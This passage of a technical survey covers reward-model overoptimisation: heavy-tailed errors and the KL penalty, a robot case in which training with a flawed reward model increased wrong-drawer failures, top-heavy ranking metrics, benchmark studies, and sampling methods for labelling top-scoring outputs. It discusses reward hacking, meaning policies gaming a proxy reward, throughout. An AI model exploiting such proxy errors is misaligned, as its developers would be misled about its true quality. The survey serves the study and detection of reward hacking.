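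The same team tested the theory in simulations with up to N = 512 samples per selection. They ran 162 settings, combining nine kinds of error, six levels of correlation between proxy score and true quality, and three distributions of true quality. Of the 54 settings with uniformly distributed quality, which most clearly match the theory's assumptions, 24 showed a statistically supported decline in true quality. These were exactly the settings whose errors followed one of the four heaviest-tailed versions of Student's t distribution. Gaussian errors never caused a decline, and Laplace errors produced plateaus. Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is almost Gaussian, caused no decline up to N = 512, although the theory predicts one eventually.

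Higher overall accuracy delayed the decline but did not prevent it. For the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32. True quality, which ranged from −1.73 to 1.73, then fell by 0.30 after the peak instead of 0.50.

Twelve further simulations used Gaussian errors of unequal size. When bad outputs had the larger errors, quality declined in four of six settings, and in the worst case it fell by 1.94, to below the level of random choice. At a correlation of 0.8, the reward model ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, yet quality peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 0.60. At the two highest correlations, quality did not decline within 512 samples. When good outputs had the larger errors, quality was highest at N = 512 in all six settings.

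### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers often rely on a KL penalty to limit the damage from reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The exponential formula weights each output by exp((q + ε)/β), where q is true quality and ε is the reward model's error. This weight splits into exp(q/β) · exp(ε/β). If the error is independent of quality, the second factor is too, so the optimised policy reaches the same true quality as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β, although it moves further from the reference policy. This holds only if the average of exp(ε/β) is finite. For a heavy-tailed error, this average is infinite at every β, so no optimal policy exists.

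When the reward model's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can reach a very high average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose that a random output from the reference policy scores above x with probability 1/x³, for any x of at least 1. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference policy, raises its average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces scores above 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs gets the same gain with 0.0024 nats. If the tail instead shrinks exponentially, with probability e^(−x), a gain of 10 points requires about 10 nats at either threshold.

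Kwa and colleagues showed that the gain in score can be arbitrarily large while the divergence from the reference policy approaches zero. If true quality has a light tail, its average must then stay close to the reference policy's. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation fails to improve true quality, not that it does harm. Their proof shows that such policies can exist, but not that training will find them. They thought training would more likely increase both score and divergence, which might still allow true quality to improve.

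They also proved that if error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. The theorem needs a stronger condition than light tails, because with Laplace errors no optimal policy exists once β falls to the error's scale. Errors with tails lighter than exponential, such as Gaussian ones, avoid this problem.

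The proof also appeared in a blog post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, which originally stated that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference policy by watching its actions. A commenter replied that the policy would have to encounter the extreme outputs during training, where their scores would make them obvious outliers. The authors accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but they remained concerned about future training methods that people can't inspect in this way.

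This reply works for a few enormous scores, but it doesn't help with the hack in the three-output example, which scores only 0.02 higher than the good answer.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also found that the tail of the error decides whether further optimisation helps, is useless or does harm. The assumption that error and goal are independent is a more serious limitation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) dropped it and found that optimisation can then do harm even when the errors have light tails.

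Kwa and colleagues give a simple counterexample. True quality has a standard Gaussian distribution. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 get a Gaussian error with variance 4, and all others get no error. An output with a score of 10 is far more likely to be mediocre with an error of at least 9 than excellent with a quality of 10. As the score rises, expected quality returns to zero, the overall average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every quality level, but they are larger for mediocre outputs, much as in the simulations with unequal errors.

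Another response is to change the penalty. The blog post suggests capping how many times more probable any output may become, which still gives some improvement under heavy-tailed errors. Best-of-N already has such a cap, because it can't make any output more than N times as probable. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compared KL divergence with higher-order Rényi divergences, which penalise large increases in probability more heavily. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed proxy rewards, gold reward rose and then fell under KL regularisation. The relationship between proxy and gold reward was steadier under the Rényi alternatives.

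### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly Gaussian, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

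Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that would maximise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model. The average score would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme ones could still exist.

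The team measured proxy scores rather than the errors themselves, but they considered light-tailed scores strong evidence of light-tailed errors. But if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, their theorem would not explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. They concluded that the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, though they also mentioned that Gao and colleagues' reward models might have had heavier tails.

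Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 answers per prompt from four language models from 2024 or earlier. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems.

For Starling 7B-alpha, one of the six, the top-scoring programs were correct 15.7 percentage points less often than average, and best-of-32 was 16.5 points less accurate than a random choice. A reward model can therefore have light-tailed scores on ordinary text and still rank too many bad outputs at the top on a particular task, because the shape of the score distribution doesn't determine which outputs score highest.

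The incorrect programs at the top tended to look more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer and slightly more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation. These are correlations, so they don't prove that polish caused the high scores. The six reward models were also poor at ranking programs in general, with accuracies between 39% and 54%.

Whether the top-scoring programs were worse than average also depended on which language model wrote them. For Eurus-7B, another of the six reward models, top-scoring programs by Llama 3 8B were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average, while those by Claude 3 Haiku were correct 12.7 points less often. Labels on the top-scoring outputs of one language model can therefore miss errors that matter for another.

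### A growing failure behind rising success

In the three-output example, average quality improved while the hack became more common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CRITICHACK*, 2026) observed the same thing in robots. They trained a robot policy to open a cabinet's middle drawer, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of the robot's attempt against the instruction. A simulator recorded what the robot actually did. In some failures, which they call wrong-object failures, the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

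| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, a second reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Anyone tracking only the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer was working.

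Robometer would also have looked accurate on the usual check, because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong object, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The overall figure mostly reflected other failures, because wrong-object failures made up only 17% of the total. Most of the others were attempts that made little progress and were easy to recognise.

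The exponential formula explains why successes and wrong-object failures both increased. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all outputs. Luo and colleagues found that successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while all attempts together averaged 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both. This did not require the reward model to score the wrong drawer above the right one.

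Under stronger optimisation, the type of outcome with the very highest scores displaces the others. This happened in two training runs on a more restricted version of the task, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that steer the robot's movements. Wrong-object failures took over and the success rate fell, as it does at large N in the three-output example.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per reward, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the initial policy and 10.0% for policies trained on true task completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion.

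Luo and colleagues also predicted these failures before training. They labelled the initial policy's attempts, scored them with the reward model, and checked whether wrong-object failures scored higher on average than the attempts they could replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy. The check flagged one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised the share of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

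The researchers also tested a repair for simulated training that needed no labels. After each attempt, they returned the objects that the instruction did not mention to their starting positions and scored newly rendered images instead. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. For training future reward models, they recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. These are bad outputs that look good, so a collection of excellent examples would not include them.

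The check was correct in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It required between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. So few labels were enough because wrong-object failures already made up 14% to 20% of the initial policy's attempts. A hack that the initial policy produces once in 10,000 outputs would have only a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 512 outputs.

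## Ranking measures that count the top most

The reward model Robometer ranked 85% of random success-failure pairs correctly, yet training with it made wrong-drawer failures much more common. That 85% is its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better output higher. Pairwise accuracy is the usual test of a reward model, and it counts every pair equally. When outputs are either good or bad, pairwise accuracy is also called the AUC (area under the curve). *A review on ranking problems in statistical learning* (2019) reports simulations in which methods that maximise AUC ranked the top of the list less well than tree-based methods that can target the top directly.

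### Equal accuracy, different winners

Suppose that a policy writes ten outputs, A to J, with true quality falling in equal steps from 1.0 for A to 0.1 for J. Two reward models each misplace one output:

- *D ranked last:* A B C E F G H I J D
- *G ranked first:* G A B C D E F H I J

Both reward models get six of the 45 pairs wrong, so both have an accuracy of 87%. The first puts six worse outputs above D, and the second puts G above six better ones. Both also have a Kendall's tau of 0.73, which is the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of wrongly ordered ones.

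Best-of-10 selection with the first reward model picks A, the best output. With the second, it picks G, whose quality of 0.4 is below the average of 0.55.

### Top-heavy measures

Top-heavy measures give more weight to mistakes near the top of a list than to mistakes lower down. Several come from research on search engines, whose users seldom look past the first results.

**Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG).** In the usual form, which Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, apply to language models, an output with true quality q at position r in the proxy ranking contributes

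(2^q − 1) / log₂(r + 1)

The sum over all outputs is then divided by its value for a perfect ranking. A variant called NDCG@k considers only the top k.

**Best-of-k regret** is the average true quality of the best of k randomly drawn outputs minus the average true quality of the one among them with the highest proxy score.

**Weighted Kendall's tau.** Each pair gets a weight, and the measure is

(weight of correctly ordered pairs − weight of wrongly ordered pairs) / total weight

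A common weight for outputs at ranks i and j is 1/i + 1/j.

**Rank-biased overlap.** Let A(d) be the share of the proxy's top d outputs that are also among the d truly best. The measure is

(1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · A(d)

summed over every depth d, with p between 0 and 1. A smaller p concentrates the weight on the first few places. For a list of ten, A(d) equals 1 from d = 10 onwards.

**Reliability at η (RETA)** is the average true quality of the fraction η of outputs with the highest proxy scores, divided by the average true quality of all outputs. A value of 1 means the top-scoring outputs are no better than a random sample.

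| Measure | Perfect ranking | D ranked last | G ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 1 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| NDCG | 1 | 0.986 | 0.866 |
| Best-of-4 regret | 0 | 0.017 | 0.180 |
| Best-of-10 regret | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Weighted tau, true ranks | 1 | 0.822 | 0.749 |
| Weighted tau, proxy ranks | 1 | 0.879 | 0.424 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.8 | 1 | 0.931 | 0.624 |
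| RETA, η = 0.1 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| RETA, η = 0.3 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.39 |

The first reward model scores higher on all the top-heavy measures, but by very different margins. The NDCG of 0.866 is not far above 0.81, the average for a random order of these ten outputs.

The two versions of weighted tau differ because one emphasises mistakes about the outputs that are truly best, while the other emphasises mistakes about those with the highest proxy scores. G is only seventh in true quality but has the highest proxy score, so misranking it counts more in the second version. Best-of-N also selects by proxy score, so that version comes closer to measuring the damage.

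The same holds for the opposite error, where a reward model ranks A last and everything else correctly. Weighted tau is then 0.17 with true ranks and 0.72 with proxy ranks, while best-of-10 returns B instead of A, a loss of only 0.1. However, proxy weights would understate the harm in reinforcement learning if the policy never learned to write outputs like A.

### RETA and the calibration curve

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed RETA in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* because they found best-of-N curves too noisy. Each point on such a curve depends on a single selected output per sample, and selecting the second-highest scorer instead gave significantly different results. RETA is steadier because it averages over a slice of the top-scoring outputs.

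The helpfulness benchmark has 100 prompts, each with 256 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model. GPT-4 rated every answer for $199 in total. Testing another reward model requires no new labels, because the model only has to score the same answers.

RETA is closely related to the calibration curve Q(u). For a single prompt, leaving out the division by average quality, it is the plain average of Q over the top slice:

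T(η) = (1/η) · ∫ Q(u) du

with the integral running from 1 − η to 1. Best-of-N quality V(N) is in turn a weighted average of T over all slices:

V(N) = ∫ N(N − 1) · η · (1 − η)^(N−2) · T(η) dη

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This follows from the earlier formula for V(N) by integrating by parts. The average η under these weights is 2/(N + 1), which gives a rule for choosing the slice: about 12% for best-of-16 and 3% for best-of-64.

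A much wider slice will miss defects at the extreme top. With η = 10%, even a complete failure in the top 0.1% of scores changes T by at most 1% of the quality range.

### Training a ranker for the top of the list

A developer can also build the emphasis on the top into training. Rudin (2009), in *The P-Norm Push*, did this for items labelled good or bad. She defines the height of a bad item as the number of good items that score no higher than it does. Training then minimises

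Σ (height of bad item)^p

summed over the bad items, with a smooth function in place of the count. With p = 1 this is the ordinary number of misordered pairs. As p grows, the sum depends more and more on the bad item with the highest score.

Suppose that A to E are good and F to J are bad. Both reward models above then misorder five of the 25 good-bad pairs. When D is ranked last, each of the five bad outputs has a height of 1, so the sum is 5 for every p. When G is ranked first, G has a height of 5 and the other bad outputs have a height of 0, so the sum is 5 for p = 1 but 625 for p = 4.

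Rudin gives an example with fourteen items and two rankers. One gets the top two items right but reverses the ten in the middle. The other produces the reverse ranking, so it gets the middle right but puts the two best items last. The objective favours the ranker with the better middle for p = 1 and p = 2, and the one with the better top from p = 3.

According to Rudin's paper, a higher p sacrifices some accuracy over the whole list, and it requires more training examples because fewer of them influence the result. Bad items with high scores have the most influence. For a reward model, these are the outputs that hack it, so this kind of objective needs labels on them.

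Boyd, Cortes and colleagues, in *Accuracy at the Top*, instead set a threshold at the top fraction τ of scores. Their loss is

½ · [P(worse item of a pair scores above the threshold) + P(better item scores below it)]

The measure uses a fraction of the list because a fixed number, such as the top ten, means something different in a list twice as long. The score threshold for that fraction moves whenever the scores change, which makes the problem hard to solve directly. The method sets the threshold at each training item's score in turn, solves a simpler problem for each, and keeps the solution whose threshold comes closest to selecting the intended fraction.

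On a small set of radar signals, 89% of the items the method ranked in the top 19% were good, the same as for a rival method, SVMperf. In the top 1%, the method scored 85% and SVMperf 35%, but the top 1% was a single item, so both figures varied widely between test splits. A third method, Infinite Push, which tries to rank the highest-placed bad item as low as possible, also scored 85% in the top 1%.

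The threshold loss ignores the order of items within the top fraction. In *Ranking the Best Instances*, Clémençon and Vayatis wanted both to find the best items and to order them, and showed that doing this in two separate stages fails. Suppose A, B and C are the good ones among the ten outputs, and the first stage selects A, B and G. A second stage that orders those three correctly has a perfect AUC even though C is missing.

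### Which pairs predict the result of optimisation

These arguments show that pairwise accuracy can miss errors at the top, but not how often this happens in practice. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this by training ten reward models that differed only in how many training labels had been randomly flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs.

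They optimised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against every reward model, using best-of-1,280 and PPO without a KL penalty. For each gold-proxy pair they calculated

(gold gain from optimising the proxy) / (gold gain from optimising the gold model)

A value of 1 means the proxy was as useful as the gold model. Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of labelled pairs, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy still produced quite different results.

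The researchers then varied the quality of the test pairs. They generated many responses to each prompt, sorted them by gold score and divided them into bins. For every combination of bins, they drew the better response from one bin and the worse response from another, repeating the sampling 64 times. They measured each proxy's accuracy on those pairs and checked how well that accuracy predicted the outcome of optimisation.

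The best predictor under PPO was accuracy on pairs of high-ranking and middling responses, while under best-of-N it was accuracy on pairs of middling and low-ranking responses. Wen and colleagues suggest that accuracy on good responses matters more under PPO because PPO optimises more aggressively and so produces responses that the gold model ranks higher.

The PPO result fits the argument that errors at the top matter most under strong optimisation. The best-of-N result is harder to explain this way, because best-of-1,280 winners come from around the top 0.1% of proxy scores. A possible explanation is that the bins are based on gold scores, and the output that a noisy proxy scores highest may have only a middling gold score.

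The study also has three limits as a guide to labelling:

- It tested which pairs are best for *evaluating* a reward model. It didn't train reward models on pairs from different bins.
- The flipped labels were random. None of the reward models had a planted preference for one type of bad output, such as the hacks in the previous section.
- The 90 gold-proxy pairs reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

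Neither winning combination compared two excellent responses with each other. Both crossed quality levels.

Wen and colleagues also compared measures on lists of five responses per prompt. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the result of optimisation.

| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, all ten pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
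| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Normalised best-of-5 gain | 0.666 | 0.670 |

The top-heavy measures had no advantage, probably because few of the lists of five random responses contained anything from the region that strong optimisation reaches. The best of five is at the 83rd percentile on average, and a top-heavy measure can't reveal errors on outputs that aren't in the list.

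Using five responses instead of two improved every measure in the table. When the researchers held the number of comparisons fixed, the extra responses still helped under best-of-N but gave no significant benefit under PPO.

### Accuracy and the onset of decline

The outcome ratio measures final performance, so it would be low whether a proxy led to a collapse or to slow, steady improvement. Wen and colleagues therefore looked at overoptimisation separately.

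They first worked out what accuracy would imply if the reward model's errors were Gaussian and independent of quality. In that case a fixed share of every gain in proxy score is real. They calculated the share numerically, but it also has a simple exact form, where a is the pairwise accuracy:

real share = sin²(π · (a − ½))

At 75% accuracy, half of a reward model's proxy gain would become true quality, and at 90% accuracy, 90% of it would.

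Some measured results clearly departed from this curve. Best-of-N selection caused almost no decline in gold score when the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels. When the gold model was instead trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold scores fell noticeably for nearly all proxies, including some with similar accuracy. Accuracy alone therefore didn't determine whether optimisation would lower the gold score, which agrees with the earlier results on heavy-tailed and unequal errors.

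### The evidence for plain accuracy

The strongest support for accuracy comes from a study with human judges. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine leading reward models to train nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. People then compared the models' anonymous answers on the website Chatbot Arena, casting 12,190 votes.

Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the resulting rating better than any other measure tested, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. The choice of test pairs mattered a great deal, since scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings of these top reward models.

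Frick and colleagues applied Spearman and Kendall correlations to each reward model's overall ranking of 20 language models, and the correlations had almost no predictive value. This isn't evidence against using them to compare outputs, which is a different task.

The researchers tested top-heavy measures using the best-of-32 curve, scored by whether answers were correct. The curve's highest point and end point predicted human ratings less well than accuracy did. The researchers caution that this may be due to DPO, in which the reward model labels a fixed set of responses once. Each preferred response was the top scorer among 16, so errors near the top could enter the training data. But the reward model never scored anything the policy wrote during training, so there was less opportunity for overoptimisation.

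The study measured only final human preference. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the untrained one, a difference within the margin of error. Without measurements during training, the study can't show whether those four had improved first and then declined.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested many more reward models. Most questions in the benchmark have one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must score the correct answer above all three. The test therefore gives somewhat more weight to the top of the ranking. A reward model that ranks one of the three incorrect answers above the correct one on every such question has a pairwise accuracy of 67% but a benchmark score of zero on those questions.

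Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with average performance on seven tasks under best-of-16. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, however, a higher score made little difference between 49.8 and 68.5. Reward models throughout that range raised the policy's average on nine tasks from 54.1 to about 60.3, the average of a comparable model trained with DPO.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse in PPO. These models came from a different base model than the policy, or were trained on different prompts than the PPO run used. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for PPO but not sufficient.

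They also reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run. This is a sensible way to compare what reward models can achieve, but it hides any later decline. A reward model whose policy peaked early and then collapsed would look as good as one whose policy reached the same peak and stayed there, so the PPO results provide little evidence about hacking.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pairs of good answers can be informative if the answers differ in how well they meet a particular user's needs. Human annotators rated both answers in each pair highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but only one met the user's needs. On a five-point scale for meeting those needs, the preferred answers averaged nearly 5 and the others about 1.5. The best reward model chose correctly no more than 76% of the time.

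Accuracy on these pairs predicted performance under best-of-N and PPO better than earlier personalisation benchmarks did. However, the researchers judged the optimised policies by the same kind of personal criteria they had used to construct the pairs, so the advantage may come from this match rather than from the high quality of both answers. This study, too, measured final performance.

### Benchmarks tuned to overoptimisation

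Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, made overoptimisation itself the target. They fitted the best-of-N parabola of Gao and colleagues to results for up to 1,024 answers to mathematics problems, producing one curve f for the true reward and another curve g for the proxy. Their measure is the area between the curves relative to the area under the first:

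γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

where x is the square root of the KL divergence. A value near zero means that the proxy is a close substitute for the true reward. Calculating γ for a single reward model took more than 500,000 model runs, so the researchers looked for a cheap benchmark that would predict it.

They tried 16 designs on 14 reward models. The table shows the share of the variation (r²) in γ that each of six of the designs explained for one policy, with correctness as the true reward.

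| Answers compared | What counts as success | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written solution and one wrong GPT-4 answer | Correct one scores higher | 0.03 |
| Solution rewritten by GPT-4o and one wrong answer from a random model | Correct one scores higher | 0.82 |
| One correct and nine wrong | Correct one beats all nine | 0.94 |
| One correct and nine wrong | Average over pairs | 0.85 |
| Three correct and three wrong | All correct ones beat all wrong ones | 0.94 |
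| Three correct and three wrong | Average over pairs | 0.89 |

The first design resembles the mathematics part of the original RewardBench. Its human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of the machine-written ones, so a reward model could score well or badly because of length alone. Drawing wrong answers from many language models also worked better than drawing them from one.

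The all-or-nothing tests predicted γ better than pairwise accuracy did on the same answers. A single wrong answer at the top is enough to fail these tests but may have little effect on an average over pairs. This result is the most direct evidence here that a stricter measure helps detect overoptimisation.

For final performance under PPO, the order was reversed, and pairwise accuracy did better than the all-or-nothing tests. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO benefits more from a steady training signal than from a strictly correct ranking. The benchmark design that best predicted PPO results had an r² of over 0.83 with them, while one that explained about 90% of the variation in γ reached only 0.74. The researchers therefore advise using γ to check a benchmark, not as the goal when designing one.

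γ comes closer to measuring hacking than a final score does, but it doesn't isolate hacking, because the area between the curves also grows when a proxy is merely imprecise and true quality levels off without falling. To test for hacking directly, researchers have to track true quality as optimisation continues, as Raychev and colleagues did, and record both its peak and any later decline.

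## Estimating errors in the top percent from few labels

Someone has to label a reward model's highest-scoring outputs to find out whether they are good. A careful label may take an expert several minutes, while scoring an output takes only one run of the reward model. A developer can therefore score a large pool of outputs and label only those with the highest scores.

### Sorting before labelling

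Suppose that each label marks an output as good or bad, and that a share p of the outputs in the top 1% of scores are good. With n labels from that slice, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.5, 100 labels from the top 1% give a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the developer labels outputs at random instead, only about one label in a hundred falls in the top 1%, so the same precision takes about 10,000 labels. For the top 0.1%, it takes about 100,000. A developer who labels only the top outputs still has to generate and score the larger number.

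The saving matters most when people do the labelling, since 10,000 GPT-4 labels would cost only about $78 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid for their RETA benchmark. Unlike labels on every answer, labels on one reward model's top 1% are of little use for evaluating another reward model that ranks different outputs first.

The sorting should happen separately for each prompt. Reward models learn from comparisons between outputs to the same prompt, so their scores for different prompts may not be comparable, and answers to a few prompts could fill the top of a single sorted list. A simple design is to generate 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts and label the highest-scoring output for each. This measures the quality of best-of-100 winners, which only approximates quality in the top percent, because 37% of the winners fall just below the true 99th percentile.

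Preference labels work too. A judge can compare top-scoring outputs with random outputs to the same prompts. If the top-scoring outputs win less than half the time, a high score predicts a worse output. 100 labels again give a standard error of about 5 percentage points on the win rate.

### Recovering the overall average

A sample that favours high scores gives a biased picture of all outputs unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose that a developer labels 100 outputs from each of three slices:

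| Slice of proxy scores | Share of all outputs | Good outputs among 100 labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.01 | 40 |
| Next 9% | 0.09 | 80 |
| Remaining 90% | 0.90 | 30 |

To estimate overall quality, the developer weights the percentage of good outputs in each slice by that slice's share of all outputs, which gives 0.01 · 40% + 0.09 · 80% + 0.90 · 30% = 34.6%. Half of the labelled outputs are good, but that unweighted figure doesn't estimate overall quality. This method is called stratified sampling, and its estimate is unbiased however the developer divides the labels among the slices, as long as every slice gets some and the outputs within each slice are chosen at random.

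The division does affect precision. In this example, the standard error is 4.9 points for the top 1% and 4.1 points for the overall average. Labeling 300 random outputs instead would reduce the overall standard error to 2.7 points, but only about three would fall in the top 1%, where the standard error would be 28 points.

Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual outputs. If random sampling would pick output i with probability p(i), and the developer picks it with probability q(i), the estimate is

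(1/n) · Σ z(i) · p(i)/q(i)

where z(i) is the label and the sum runs over the n labelled outputs. An output that is ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much, which cancels the bias. The method requires that q(i) is never zero for an output that could affect the result, and that the weights don't vary too wildly.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, used importance sampling within strata to estimate how often classifiers make mistakes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that their classifier misread 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave a mean squared error about one-ninth that of 100 random labels. On a smaller set of digits, importance sampling did better without strata. On a breast cancer dataset, poorly chosen probabilities made importance sampling slightly worse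 than random sampling until they added strata. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, reported gains of up to ten times on image datasets by grouping images by how accurate they expected the model to be.

Both teams wanted to estimate the overall error rate, and they made their estimates more precise by predicting where the errors were. A reward model's score identifies the outputs that optimisation will select but doesn't predict the model's errors. Sorting by score therefore gives a precise estimate of the error rate among those outputs, but not necessarily of the overall rate.

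Importance weights also show when a developer can reuse labels for a different N. Suppose that the labels are on best-of-M winners and the developer wants V(N), the average true quality of best-of-N winners. A winner at quantile u gets the weight N·u^(N−1) / (M·u^(M−1)), and the average squared weight is

N² / (M · (2N − M))

if M is less than 2N, and infinite otherwise. Roughly, dividing the number of labels by this figure gives the number of labels on best-of-N winners that would be equally informative. For N = 64, it is 32 for random labels (M = 1) but only 2.3 for labels on best-of-16 winners. In the other direction, labels on best-of-64 winners can't give a dependable estimate for N = 16, because a few low-scoring winners would carry enormous weights. For the same reason, labels on winners alone are a poor basis for the overall average, so an audit should include some random outputs.

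### Extreme value theory and the Hill estimator

Some methods try to avoid labels by studying the shape of the top scores. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain its main result by analogy with the central limit theorem. Averages of many different kinds of data follow a bell curve, and values above a high threshold follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The amount by which a value X exceeds the threshold t satisfies

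P(X − t ≤ x | X > t) ≈ 1 − (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale and γ sets the shape. The tail is heavy when γ is positive and exponential when γ = 0, and it stops at a maximum value when γ is negative.

The shape γ strongly affects extrapolation. If 10% of values exceed 5 and σ = 1, the value that only one in 1,000 exceeds is about 6.8 for γ = −0.5, 9.6 for γ = 0 and 23 for γ = 0.5.

For heavy tails, the usual way to estimate γ is the Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill published in 1975. Sort the values from largest to smallest, X₁ ≥ X₂ ≥ …, choose a cut-off k, and average the logarithms of how far the top k values exceed the next one:

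γ̂ = (1/k) · Σ log(Xᵢ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎)

with i running from 1 to k. If the five largest values are 30, 20, 15, 12 and 10 and k = 4, the average of log 3, log 2, log 1.5 and log 1.2 is 0.59. In a tail of that shape, values above 2x are about 3.2 times rarer than values above x.

The standard error is roughly γ/√k, so four values leave an uncertainty of about 0.3 around this estimate. A larger k reduces the random error but biases the estimate by including values from the body of the distribution, where the formula doesn't hold. Statisticians therefore look for a k that is small compared with the sample but large enough to keep the random error low.

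Adding 10 to every score leaves a reward model's predictions unchanged, but it lowers the Hill estimate in the example from 0.59 to 0.35. A developer therefore has to choose a fixed reference point before using the estimator on proxy scores.

### Choosing how cautiously to select

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the maximum score as the reference point. They rescale proxy scores to lie between 0 and 1 and apply the Hill estimator to the gap between each score and 1. With r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … for the sorted scores of N outputs to one prompt, the estimate is

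κ̂ = (1/K) · Σ log((1 − r₍ₖ₊₁₎) / (1 − rᵢ))

where i runs from 1 to the cut-off K = k. The model behind it is that a share g^(1/κ) of outputs score within g of the maximum. For g = 0.1, that is 1% of outputs if κ = 0.5, 10% if κ = 1 and 32% if κ = 2.

Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a "heavy tail", meaning that many outputs score just below the maximum. This differs from the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier, where a few outputs get enormous scores.

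The method uses κ̂ to decide how strongly to favour high scores for each prompt:

1. Generate and score N outputs, and calculate κ̂ from the top √N.
2. Set α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median estimate across prompts.
3. Give an output with score r the weight [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)), where λ controls how steeply weights rise with the score.
4. Choose one output at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.

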